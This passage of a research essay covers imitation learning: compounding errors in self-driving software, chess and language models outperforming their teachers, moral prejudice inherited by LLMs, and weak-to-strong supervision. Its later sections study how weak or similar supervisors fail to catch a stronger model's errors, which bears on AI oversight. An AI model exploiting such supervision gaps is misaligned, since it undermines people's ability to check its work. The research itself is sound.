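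Speeding near schools is a better candidate for a copied flaw, because many people do it. But the software may have missed the sign or failed to recognize that the school zone was active. Claims Journal reported a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. If a company offers an aggressive driving setting, some of the aggression is also its own choice. Failing to stop at stop signs is not clear evidence of imitation either, because Tesla's cars did it when engineers still wrote the driving rules.

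The answers NHTSA asked for could narrow down the cause. If they show that the system correctly identified a red light and planned to go anyway, they would rule out misperception. Attributing the behavior to imitation would also require knowing how often the drivers in the training video did the same thing in the same situation.

### How small mistakes grow

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much worse a cloned driving policy can perform when it drifts and its errors compound.

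Suppose a drive has *T* steps and each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1. In situations the demonstrator encountered, the imitator makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected extra penalty over the drive would be at most *εT*. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere no driver was recorded, and the imitator gets every later step wrong too. The first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps, with probability at most *ε* at each, and can add a penalty of at most *T*. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most *T* × *ε* × *T*, or *εT*².

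With an error rate *ε* of 0.001 and a drive of *T* = 100 steps, *εT* is 0.1 and *εT*² is 10. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises *εT* to 0.2 and *εT*² to 40.

The squared figure is an upper bound. If a single mistake ruins every step after it, the expected number of wrong steps in a 100-step drive is about 4.9, because roughly 9.5% of drives contain a mistake and those drives go wrong about halfway through on average. Mistakes on real roads are less damaging than this assumes. The cameras in Musk's demonstration ran at 36 frames per second, so software that chose an action for every frame would get through 100 steps in under three seconds and, at this error rate, make a mistake about twice a minute. It could not get across town if it never recovered from a mistake. Lanes leave some room for error, and recordings of human driving include small drifts and corrections.

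### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, reduces the problem by having the demonstrator say what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. This is repeated for several rounds, and in each round the imitator is retrained on the original demonstrations and all the answers so far.

The extra cost is then at most about *uTε*, where *ε* is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. If a driver can steer straight back into the lane, *u* is about 1, and the example above comes to 0.1 instead of 10. If the wrong action sends the car off a cliff, even the best driver can't undo it, so *u* can be as large as the number of steps left, and the advantage disappears.

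Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game. An imitator trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off the track. Adding more laps helped little, because the laps were similar and rarely showed the player recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the imitator no longer fell off.

Rolling stops are beyond its reach, like passing cyclists too closely, if the driver who supplies the corrections has the same habit.

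### Newer results on compounding

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the squared growth is not inevitable. The result applies to imitators that use one rule for every step, rather than a separate rule for each, and are trained to give a high probability to the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions, which is how developers normally train language models. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that the imitator ever departs from the demonstrator during a drive falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the drive is. Even if everything after the first departure is lost, the expected loss then grows only in proportion to *T*. If the total at stake is fixed, as in a pass-or-fail driving test, the expected loss does not grow with the length of the drive.

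This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because they held the error rate per step fixed while the drive got longer. In the setting that Foster and colleagues studied, a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step falls. Foster and colleagues also found that DAgger-style corrections do not, in general, improve the worst case without further assumptions about the problem.

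Steering is harder to imitate than word choice, because a steering angle can be slightly wrong at every moment. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, the ratio of the imitator's error in use to its error on the demonstrations grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the demonstrator acts smoothly and the physical system tends to settle down by itself. For example, if the imitator's reactions made each deviation 10% larger at the next step, a deviation of 1 millimeter would become almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

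The proof covers imitators that react smoothly, without randomness, and only to the current situation. Its result may not hold for imitators that plan several actions at once, act partly at random, or are trained on more varied demonstrations.

In all these results, the demonstrator is the standard to match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, considers a demonstrator who makes random errors and an imitator that should do as well as the demonstrator would without those errors. If the imitator has only recordings, the number it needs can grow exponentially. This might happen because recordings of faultless drives soon become too rare to collect as the drives get longer. A driver who lapses on 5% of steps completes 100 steps without a lapse in about 0.6% of recordings, or one in 170, and 200 steps in about one in 28,500.

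The paper proves that interaction can avoid this. It analyzes on-policy distillation, in which the student acts for itself and the flawed teacher gives feedback on the situations the student reaches. The number of examples needed then grows much more slowly with length, and in some settings does not grow at all. The method helps against random lapses, but not against a habit like rolling through every stop sign.

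### When compounding makes a demonstrator's flaw worse

Compounding enlarges the imitator's own mistakes, but not a flaw that the demonstrator shows all the time. After a rolling stop, the car is on the far side of the intersection at a few miles an hour. Nearly every recorded driver has been in the same position, so the software has plenty of examples of what to do next. It can roll through a thousand stop signs without its rolling stops getting faster.

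Software that copies a flaw can crash more often than the drivers it learned from if the flaw leads to situations that the recordings never show a driver recovering from. For example, the drivers might follow the car in front too closely, but it happens never to brake hard in the recordings. The software learns to leave the same short gap. When the car in front does brake hard, a human driver would probably slam on the brakes, but the software has no example of that and may react too late. It would then crash more often than the drivers even though it tailgates no more than they did.

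The software can make the drivers' flaw worse. If the drivers all go 5 mph over the limit, the software will usually do the same. If a small error of its own then takes it to 10 mph over, it may go even faster, because its training data has no examples of drivers slowing down from that speed.

Grading the clips can make this worse. A labeler may throw out a clip in which a driver gets too close to the car in front, brakes sharply and just avoids hitting it, because a five-star Uber driver would not have handled the situation that way. That removes a bad example of following distance, but also one of the few examples of how to recover from a dangerous situation. A better edit would cut the approach and keep the few seconds from when the driver brakes.

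## Models trained on many flawed experts

Goldberg's formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they applied the same weights to every patient. A model that imitates thousands of people can outperform them by a much larger margin, even if its training data doesn't show which of them were right.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on game records from the chess website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in a record. The records included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules, the board or the players' ratings.

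One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500. The first was rated about 450 to 500 points higher than any player it had learned from. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93% of the available game points. The models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures.

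A weak player often plays reasonably well until one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often a decent one. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move the first model played at low temperature, and after the moves it might have played at a temperature of 1. The low-temperature moves were better by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. The model still picked the move Stockfish rated best only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. It made fewer of its players' blunders without any deeper knowledge of chess.

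The third model did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In their explanation, the better players share the same gaps in knowledge. In positions that came up often, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than the weaker groups did. That fits the explanation, though it could also mean that more of them had found the right move.

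### When the most common answer is the best one

Suppose *k* experts answer the same questions equally often, and expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). An imitator with unlimited data and a temperature of 1 gives each answer with the average probability:

- *f*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) × [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + … + *fₖ*(*y*|*x*)]

In this setting, a model that copies the experts' answers in proportion to their frequency has an expected score equal to the average of the experts' expected scores, so it never beats the best expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, the model beats the best expert if and only if always giving the most common answer would.

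An imitator can correct even a single expert's errors if they are random. Suppose an expert picks at random among *M* options with probability *ρ* and otherwise picks the one best option. The best option then comes up with probability 1 − *ρ* + *ρ*/*M*, and each wrong one with probability *ρ*/*M*, so the best option is the most common for any *ρ* below 1. With 20 options and an expert who picks at random 90% of the time, the best option comes up 14.5% of the time and each wrong one 4.5%. An imitator that always picks the most common option is right every time. If this expert instead made the same wrong choice whenever it missed the best option, the imitator would be wrong every time.

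Zhang and colleagues consider a group of experts who are each perfect on one subject and guess at random on all the others. With ten such experts and 20 options per question, the correct answer again gets 14.5% of the experts' responses, and each wrong answer gets 4.5%. An imitator that picks the most common response therefore answers every subject correctly, and it beats every expert on any test that covers at least two subjects.

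### A hundred experts who are mostly wrong

Chess players share some habits, so it is hard to say how random their errors are. Abreu and colleagues controlled the randomness by inventing both the experts and the facts. They took a large network of real facts, such as who worked where, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that the language model GPT-2 could not have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated expert believed a random share of the true facts and, for each of the others, a false version that swapped in another name of the same type, such as one country for another. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on millions of short paragraphs stating the experts' beliefs.

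With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0. This is possible because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the true answer to any question, while the other 80 are spread across many false ones. At a temperature of 1, the model stayed close to the experts' own level. A small group would not be enough, because with five such experts there is a 33% chance that none knows a given fact.

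Abreu and colleagues call this *skill denoising*. It depends on the experts making different mistakes. The second mode, *skill selection*, can work even when the experts share misconceptions, provided people write more about what they know.

For example, a doctor might be right about 90% of medical questions and 30% of legal ones, and a lawyer the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each would score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copied the text in proportion, by sampling at a temperature of 1, would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. This is higher than either expert's score, which would be impossible if everyone answered every question equally often. If each instead wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject, the model would score 42%.

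For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if the following holds on average over the test questions:

- (*a*'s score − *b*'s score) × (*a*'s share of the text − *b*'s share of the text) > 0

In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when the doctor and the lawyer write mainly on their own subjects, and −0.36 when they write mainly on each other's. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the doctor were better at both subjects and wrote most of the text on both, the product would be positive, but adding any of the lawyer's answers would make the model worse than the doctor.

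In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a few specialties. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, but with enough experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their specialties. The false beliefs again came from swapping names, so the experiment seems to test scattered errors more than one widespread misconception.

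The third mode, *skill generalization*, covers questions that no expert can answer alone. One expert might know where a woman works, and another might know which city her employer is in. A larger model trained on both kinds of fact named the correct city 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it was correct more than 60% of the time.

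### From chess blunders to moral ones

Chess moves and invented facts have right answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Extending these results to morals is an inference that neither study tested.

Individual lapses, such as a tired customer shouting at a waiter, will probably mostly cancel out. A prejudice that most people in an era share, such as the view that women are unfit to vote, will probably survive, and a low temperature will probably strengthen it, as it did when most of the cashier's customers kept the extra change. The same probably applies to attitudes that most humans hold toward other species.

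Selection might keep the model from copying people's moral flaws if those with better moral judgment wrote more about the matters they judged well. It is hard to know whether they do, because strong feelings also make people write. Someone with a deep hatred of a minority may write about it far more often than a fair-minded neighbor does. The model's answer to a moral question may also depend on how the question is worded. Philosophers and campaigners probably write much of the text that asks whether eating pigs is wrong, while cooks, farmers and food writers produce most of the text that mentions pork. A model could therefore learn to be critical when asked about eating pigs but approving when pork is mentioned.

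The third mode offers more hope. If one person writes that pain matters regardless of who feels it, and another writes that fish feel pain, a model could combine the two claims and object to a fishing practice that neither writer had considered. But a low temperature does not produce new ideas of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence of solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

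### How language models value animals

Attitudes to animals are a useful test because most people in Western countries accept meat-eating, while a minority think it gravely wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much speciesism (treating individuals worse because of their species) is justified, but an imitator will probably pick up the majority's attitude whether or not it is a flaw.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, asked 17 language models whether each of 1,003 everyday remarks, such as praise for a new pigskin jacket, was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the remarks and three people checked them. On average, the models called 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% wrong. They judged 49% of the remarks about fur wrong, 38% of those about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. This order roughly matches how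 strongly Western societies disapprove of each practice.

In another test, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They went along with the sentence 59% of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. Pigs are not obviously less able to suffer than dogs, so the difference looks like a local custom learned from the training text.

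Neither test can show whether the models copied the human attitude or amplified it, because nobody gave people the same remarks and sentences. To compare the models with people, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models three sets of questions that psychologists had already asked Americans.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with speciesist statements (1 to 7) | about 3.6 on average | 1.8 to 3.3 |
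| Save humans, or dogs or pigs, from drowning | favor humans | favor humans more strongly; nearly always save 1 human over 100 animals |
| Cure a human or a chimpanzee of equal mental capacity | favor the human | no preference |
| Cure a human of low capacity or a chimpanzee of high capacity | favor the human | five of seven favor the chimpanzee |
| Cure a human of high capacity or one of low capacity | slightly favor high capacity | nearly all strongly favor high capacity |

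If speciesism is a flaw, the models corrected it in their stated opinions and in the choices involving chimpanzees, but amplified it in the drowning cases. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' choices depend on mental capacity rather than species, which would explain all three results. This rule is not clearly a moral improvement, because someone who follows it will be more willing than most people to let a person with a severe cognitive disability die to save a cleverer one.

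These answers call for caution because the questionnaires were probably in the models' training data. The cases about curing one of two patients also state each patient's mental capacity outright, which encourages the reader to use it. *Speciesism in AI* covers models up to mid-2025, and later ones may answer differently, though newer versions were not reliably more critical. Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet called 30%, 19% and 21% of the everyday remarks wrong, respectively.

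Selection by context would produce this split between opinions and remarks. A statement about the legal rights of chimpanzees resembles academic and campaigning text, whereas a remark about new boots resembles a shopping review. But developers had also trained all these models further after the base model, and may have made them sound more progressive on explicit questions. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that both the text and the later training matter, but could not separate their effects.

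A model's answers to questions are also weak evidence of how it will act. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) lists several other recent tests of models' attitudes to animals, all of which score written answers. One of them, MANTA, uses ordinary requests in which the animals' interests are only implicit, followed by three rounds of argument to test whether the model gives way. Even this test does not show whether a model that disapproves of bullfighting would refuse to buy a tourist tickets to a bullfight.

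### Models that have read only old books

Modern chat models are trained on text from many periods and then trained further to correct their behavior. Models trained only on old text are closer to pure imitation, and the prejudices of the people who wrote it are easier to recognize. Asking a modern model to play a Victorian is a poor substitute because the model may bring in present-day norms, as *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns.

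*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, whose training text ends at dates between 1875 and 1930. The largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. According to talkie-lm's own page for the model, *talkie 13b*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, measured talkie's moral views on 12 subjects, including contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and married women's paid work. They turned questions from old American opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is", which the model completed with a one-word verdict and then a reason. They ran each sentence 25 times at a temperature of 1 and mostly kept the side that came up most often.

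Talkie's answers opposed those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 10 of the 12 subjects. They described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". They also described hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable, though the answers on this subject and on euthanasia were split. People who chatted with Talkie often noticed that its answers supported equality in general but not for particular groups, an inconsistency that many people in 1930 shared.

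The figure of 10 out of 12 probably overstates the usual gap, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects and forced GPT-5.5 to take a side after it avoided doing so in 94 of 300 early attempts. The two models also differ in much more than the age of their text. Talkie's makers have released a version trained on modern text with the same design and amount of training computation, and Yakura and colleagues recommend using it in future work.

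Gallup polls are a better test of whether talkie copied the majority of its time. Gallup had asked Americans about eight of the 12 subjects, and talkie agreed with the majority on five. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls also date from between 1936 and 1969, so talkie could disagree with them and still match the opinion of 1930. On these figures, talkie clearly lacks today's majority views, but eight subjects are too few to show how closely it matches the old ones. None of the 12 subjects concerned animals.

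Smaller models give more vivid but weaker evidence. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted two of them with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", one produced the stock hostile figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a statistical report and invented its numbers, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province a few lines away. Given a neutral opening for a news item, this second model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, and the first prompt asked for the topic. Still, they are consistent with a model reproducing a prejudice in the contexts where it appeared in the training text.

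*Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise warns that its model of classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank, but does not measure this. *TimeCapsule* (2026) examined how a model trained on nineteenth-century text arranges 50 words about civilization and empire. That model placed "progress" close to words for domination, while a modern model placed it near "invention" and "machine".

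The prejudices that writers share therefore depend on when they wrote. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment* (Leach, 2023) found that words of moral concern became more closely associated with people, animals and nature over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A model trained on 1990s text would start from a different majority view than talkie does, but it would have blind spots too. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that today's models will spread present-day mistakes and make them harder to correct. To study how values change, they trained 18 models on text from nine centuries.

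Old text records the views of only some of the people who were alive. *Chronologic* (2026) calls the written record a biased sample of past behavior and doubts that a model of texts is a model of the minds behind them. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* notes that the characters talkie plays tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen, often in London. These were the people who got into print. Housemaids and colonial subjects knew more about how servants and colonies were treated, but they wrote much less of the text on those subjects. There, the second factor in the two-expert inequality probably had the wrong sign.

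## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones

A model that learns from many people can outperform all of them because their separate mistakes partly cancel. A single demonstrator's mistakes do not cancel in this way, but an imitator that already knows a lot can still outperform the demonstrator. Suppose a beginner in French sorts sentences into correct and incorrect piles and makes some mistakes. A fluent speaker who looks through the piles will soon see how the sentences were meant to be sorted, and can then sort new ones better than the beginner.

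### A student that outperforms its supervisor

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether language models can do the same. People may one day have to train models whose work they cannot reliably judge, and in these experiments a small model stood in for the people. For each task, the researchers took four steps:

- They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct answers.
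- They had it label the other half, mistakes included.
- They fine-tuned a larger base model, the strong student, on those labels.
- They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

- PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

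In one test, AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of photographs, supplied labels for a newer model. The newer model reached 64.2% with these labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 42%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students nearly always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst when the models served as reward models and learned from ratings used to train ChatGPT, with students usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Of these tasks, reward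 modeling is the closest to how developers train chat assistants.

Four of the 22 language tasks came from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions such as whether an excuse is valid or whether a judgment of someone's character is right. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their charts with random numbers, for confidentiality, so there are no separate results for ethics. Even a high PGR on these tasks would be hard to interpret, because the correct answers are human moral judgments. If the people who wrote them shared a prejudice, a student that recovered the whole gap would have it too.

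### Why longer training can make the student worse

Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the student would match them all and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero, so the gains depend on stopping training before that happens.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. But finding the peak requires correct answers, and someone with enough of those would not need the weak supervisor.

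Burns and colleagues checked how often each student agreed with its supervisor, which confirmed that the students were copying mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a mistake on at least 10%. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them.

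Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed a simple case mathematically. Each of their examples contains an easy clue to the right answer, a hard clue or both. The weak network can use only the easy clues and guesses when there are none. When both clues are present, its labels are mostly right, so a stronger network can learn from those examples what the hard clue means. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the stronger network can get almost everything right while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. When they kept training it until it matched every label, its error rate rose back to about the weak network's.

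To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training. The student no longer aims only at the supervisor's label, but at a mixture of that label and its own current verdict:

- target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's verdict

Suppose the supervisor thinks a joke is 70% likely to be acceptable, but the student judges it unacceptable, which counts as 0. If *α* is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Training then pushes the student toward calling the joke unacceptable, although the supervisor leaned the other way. The researchers raised *α* from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student first learned from the labels what the task was.

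The confidence term raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. It made small students slightly worse. The term strengthens the answers the student already favors, which helps when the student is usually right. If a base model has picked up a prejudice that its supervisor does not share, the term would make the prejudice harder to correct.

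### Inherited and filtered error

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, build on earlier theory about which of a supervisor's errors reach the student. Every student can express some patterns and not others. It learns the patterns in the labels that it can express, mistaken ones included, and the rest averages out. For a student that finds the best fit it can to the labels, measured by squared error, the result is exact:

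- supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part
- student's error = floor + inherited part

The student's error floor is the error it would have even with perfect labels, because it can't express everything that matters. The student has less error than its supervisor whenever the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than this floor.

Suppose two clerks, Anna and Ben, score applications for hardship grants. Half the applicants have foreign names, and the clerks read half of each group's forms before lunch. Anna scores foreign names 1 point too low and other names 1 point too high. Hunger also lowers her scores by 2 points before lunch, and she scores 2 points too high afterward. Her two errors add up to 3 points on half the forms and 1 point on the other half, so her average squared error is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. Ben makes the same two errors, but his are 2 points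 for the name and 1 for lunch, so his average squared error is also 5.

A student now learns from one clerk's scores. It can see the applicant's name but not the time of day. It also can't read the handwritten letters that come with the forms, which gives it a floor of 2.

| Clerk | Squared error from names | Squared error from lunch | Clerk's total | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
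| Ben | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

These totals match an example from Li and Cai in which two supervisors are equally accurate, but one produces a student that is better than its supervisor and the other produces a student that is worse than its supervisor.

Anna's student is more accurate than Anna, but it scores foreign names exactly as unfairly as she does. All of the improvement comes from filtering out the effect of her hunger. PGR measures only overall performance, so a student can have a high PGR and still have copied all of its supervisor's prejudice.

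A student can also spread a prejudice to more people. A third clerk might take 4 points off foreign names, but only after lunch. The student can't tell morning applications from afternoon ones, so the best fit to the clerk's scores takes 2 points off every foreign name. Applicants whom the clerk would have treated fairly in the morning then lose points too.

The result is exact only for squared error and for students that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas fine-tuning a language model also changes its features. Li and Cai tested the result only on synthetic data. Taken literally, the theory implies that a large model, which can express almost any pattern, should inherit almost every error, but Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer errors, probably because training was short. In a short training run, what a student copies depends more on which patterns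 it learns quickly than on which it could learn eventually.

What a student learned before training on the teacher's labels also matters. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn the easy, task-specific part of a problem from its teacher while keeping its own earlier knowledge of a hard part that the teacher never learned. The paper also analyzes simple models trained with a penalty on large weights, which keeps them from becoming too complicated. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, the teacher will have fitted chance patterns in its data, and a student with a suitable penalty can do better. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above the best level, a student trained in the same way never does better, so it can't improve on a teacher whose rule is too simple.

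### Consistent prejudice and erratic misjudgment

A bias against foreign names is a simple rule that a student can apply from the name alone, and a language model can recognize foreign names before fine-tuning. A supervisor's bad mood usually can't be detected from the form that the student reads. A student will therefore probably inherit a simple, consistent prejudice and filter out most erratic misjudgments. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used a supervisor with a moral prejudice.

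The best support for it comes from experiments in which Burns and colleagues varied which labels were wrong but not how many. In one, on science questions, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another experiment, they flipped the labels of the longest questions, which is also a simple rule, and students learned these errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

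If a pattern is easy enough to copy, the student's better knowledge hardly helps. Another experiment made imitation as easy as possible by writing the supervisor's verdict into each question, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

Human supervisors may be easier to copy than small models, because a base model has been trained extensively to predict what people write, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. A model trained on millions of prejudiced remarks would need few labels to infer that its supervisor shares the prejudice.

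Some prejudices are more complex, though. For example, a manager may undervalue women only when they contradict him in front of clients. A student given transcripts of the meetings might learn this pattern, but it would need many more examples than to learn a general bias against women.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) provides the closest evidence on bias between groups. It studies teachers that have seen too few examples of a minority group. In a standard illustration, most photographs of cows show pasture and most of camels show desert, so a teacher may rely on the background and mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

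Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that a student with enough labels always beats its teacher if the minority makes up the same share of the teacher's and the student's training data. If the shares differ, the student may fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Suppose 5% of the patients a medical model learned from belonged to a minority. To be fair, a developer might then make the minority 40% of the records that the model labels for a student. The teacher's judgments about that group would still be poor, and the student would learn from many more of them.

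Liu and colleagues found a remedy that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. After the first round of training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a method that tolerates wrong labels. This helped consistently across ten pairs of teachers and students. But their teachers had learned from labels that were not slanted against the minority, and erred because they had seen too few examples from it. A prejudiced person may have met plenty of foreign applicants and still consistently mark them down, and a student could become very confident about that pattern.

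### Models that make the same mistakes

A student has less to gain from a supervisor that resembles it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more similar models' mistakes are than chance would produce. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Two equally accurate models that agree on 91% are halfway from chance to perfect agreement and score 0.5. The measure, CAPA, also takes account of how confident the models are, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

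Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where they were less like their supervisors. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning each model gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, developers who replace a weak supervisor with a strong one will get more accurate labels, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones the student would have made anyway.

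Similarity also distorts how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and every judge tended to give higher marks to models similar to it, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen). A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades will tend to mark those mistakes as correct.

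Comparing several supervisors can reveal errors that differ between them, but not an error they all share. Suppose three clerks give an applicant 6, 7 and 8 points. The applicant may deserve 7, with the clerks wrong by −1, 0 and 1. Or the applicant may deserve 10, with all three clerks taking off 3 points for a foreign name on top of those errors. The scores are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show which is true.

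Li and Cai show that this can reverse the decision whether to train a student. They construct two situations with the same inputs and the same labels from two supervisors, but different right answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 point higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 points lower in the other. A method that uses only the labels cannot distinguish the two situations, so in the worse case it does no better than a coin toss at deciding whether training a student will help.

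Correct labels from outside the group of supervisors make it possible to decide how much weight to give each one. Li and Cai show that relatively few labels may be enough, because the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, rather than on the size of the student. But no choice of weights can remove a fault that is the same in every supervisor.

Collier's test at St George's worked without anyone knowing what score an applicant deserved, but only because he already knew that sex and race should make no difference to the right score. He could not have learned this by comparing one prejudiced assessor with another.

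### Choosing which labels to trust

Some newer methods discard the labels most likely to be wrong. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each math problem ten times and kept only the problems on which it gave mostly the same answer. On a set of school math problems, this raised the PGR of a large Llama model from 7% to 99%. Strict filtering also removed hard problems, because the weak model rarely answered them consistently. Shi and colleagues then had the improved student answer the discarded problems and added its most consistent answers to the training data. This raised the PGR to about 120%, which means the student did better than one trained on the correct answers.

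A filter like this could do harm when the labels are moral judgments. A supervisor with a firm prejudice gives the same unfair answer all ten times, so the filter keeps that answer. The supervisor's answers are more likely to vary on difficult dilemmas, and the filter removes those. The student would then learn from labels in which the prejudice is more common than it was before filtering.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, try to predict whether a weak teacher's label is right. They train a small network on questions with known answers. The network uses the teacher's internal activations, the numbers the teacher computes while producing an answer, to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They then apply it to new questions without known answers and train the student only on the labels with the highest scores. In one test, a teacher with 1 billion parameters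 labeled data for a student with 13 billion. The teacher was right on 43% of general knowledge questions.

| Student's training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8% |
| Teacher's labels, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agreed | 76.7% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

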